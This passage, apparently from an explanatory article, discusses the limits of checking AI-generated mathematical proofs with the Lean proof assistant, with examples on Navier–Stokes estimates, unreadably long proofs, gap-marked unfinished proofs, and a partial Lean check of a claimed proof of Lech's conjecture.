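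The same mismatch can occur in research. OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, has an estimate that requires four extra derivatives of a function. Bastounis and colleagues found that the corresponding Lean result requires five and that its proof uses a somewhat different argument. They say that the Lean proof doesn't confirm the paper's argument, though they don't say the paper is wrong. To check a model's written reasoning with Lean, we would need to know that the translation preserved each step.

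A proof can also be correct without anyone being able to follow it. Alpöge said written versions of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Two days after the proof's release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of AI models, but it relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. So checking a proof in Lean can't replace process supervision for developers who want reasoning that people can follow.

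Unfinished proofs are also hard to score. Lean lets users mark a gap with `sorry` and continue, but a proof with a gap doesn't count as complete. Counting the gaps wouldn't measure progress, because a single gap may stand for a routine calculation or for the entire difficulty of the theorem.

Lean can confirm the parts that are finished. One of OpenAI's papers from October 2026 claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The accompanying Lean file proves only a corollary from the paper, though Buzzard still calls this an impressive achievement. The check confirms that the corollary is true, but doesn't measure how much credit it deserves as progress toward the conjecture. Assessing that still takes a judge or a marking scheme, with the same risk of undervaluing an unfamiliar route as in olympiad grading.
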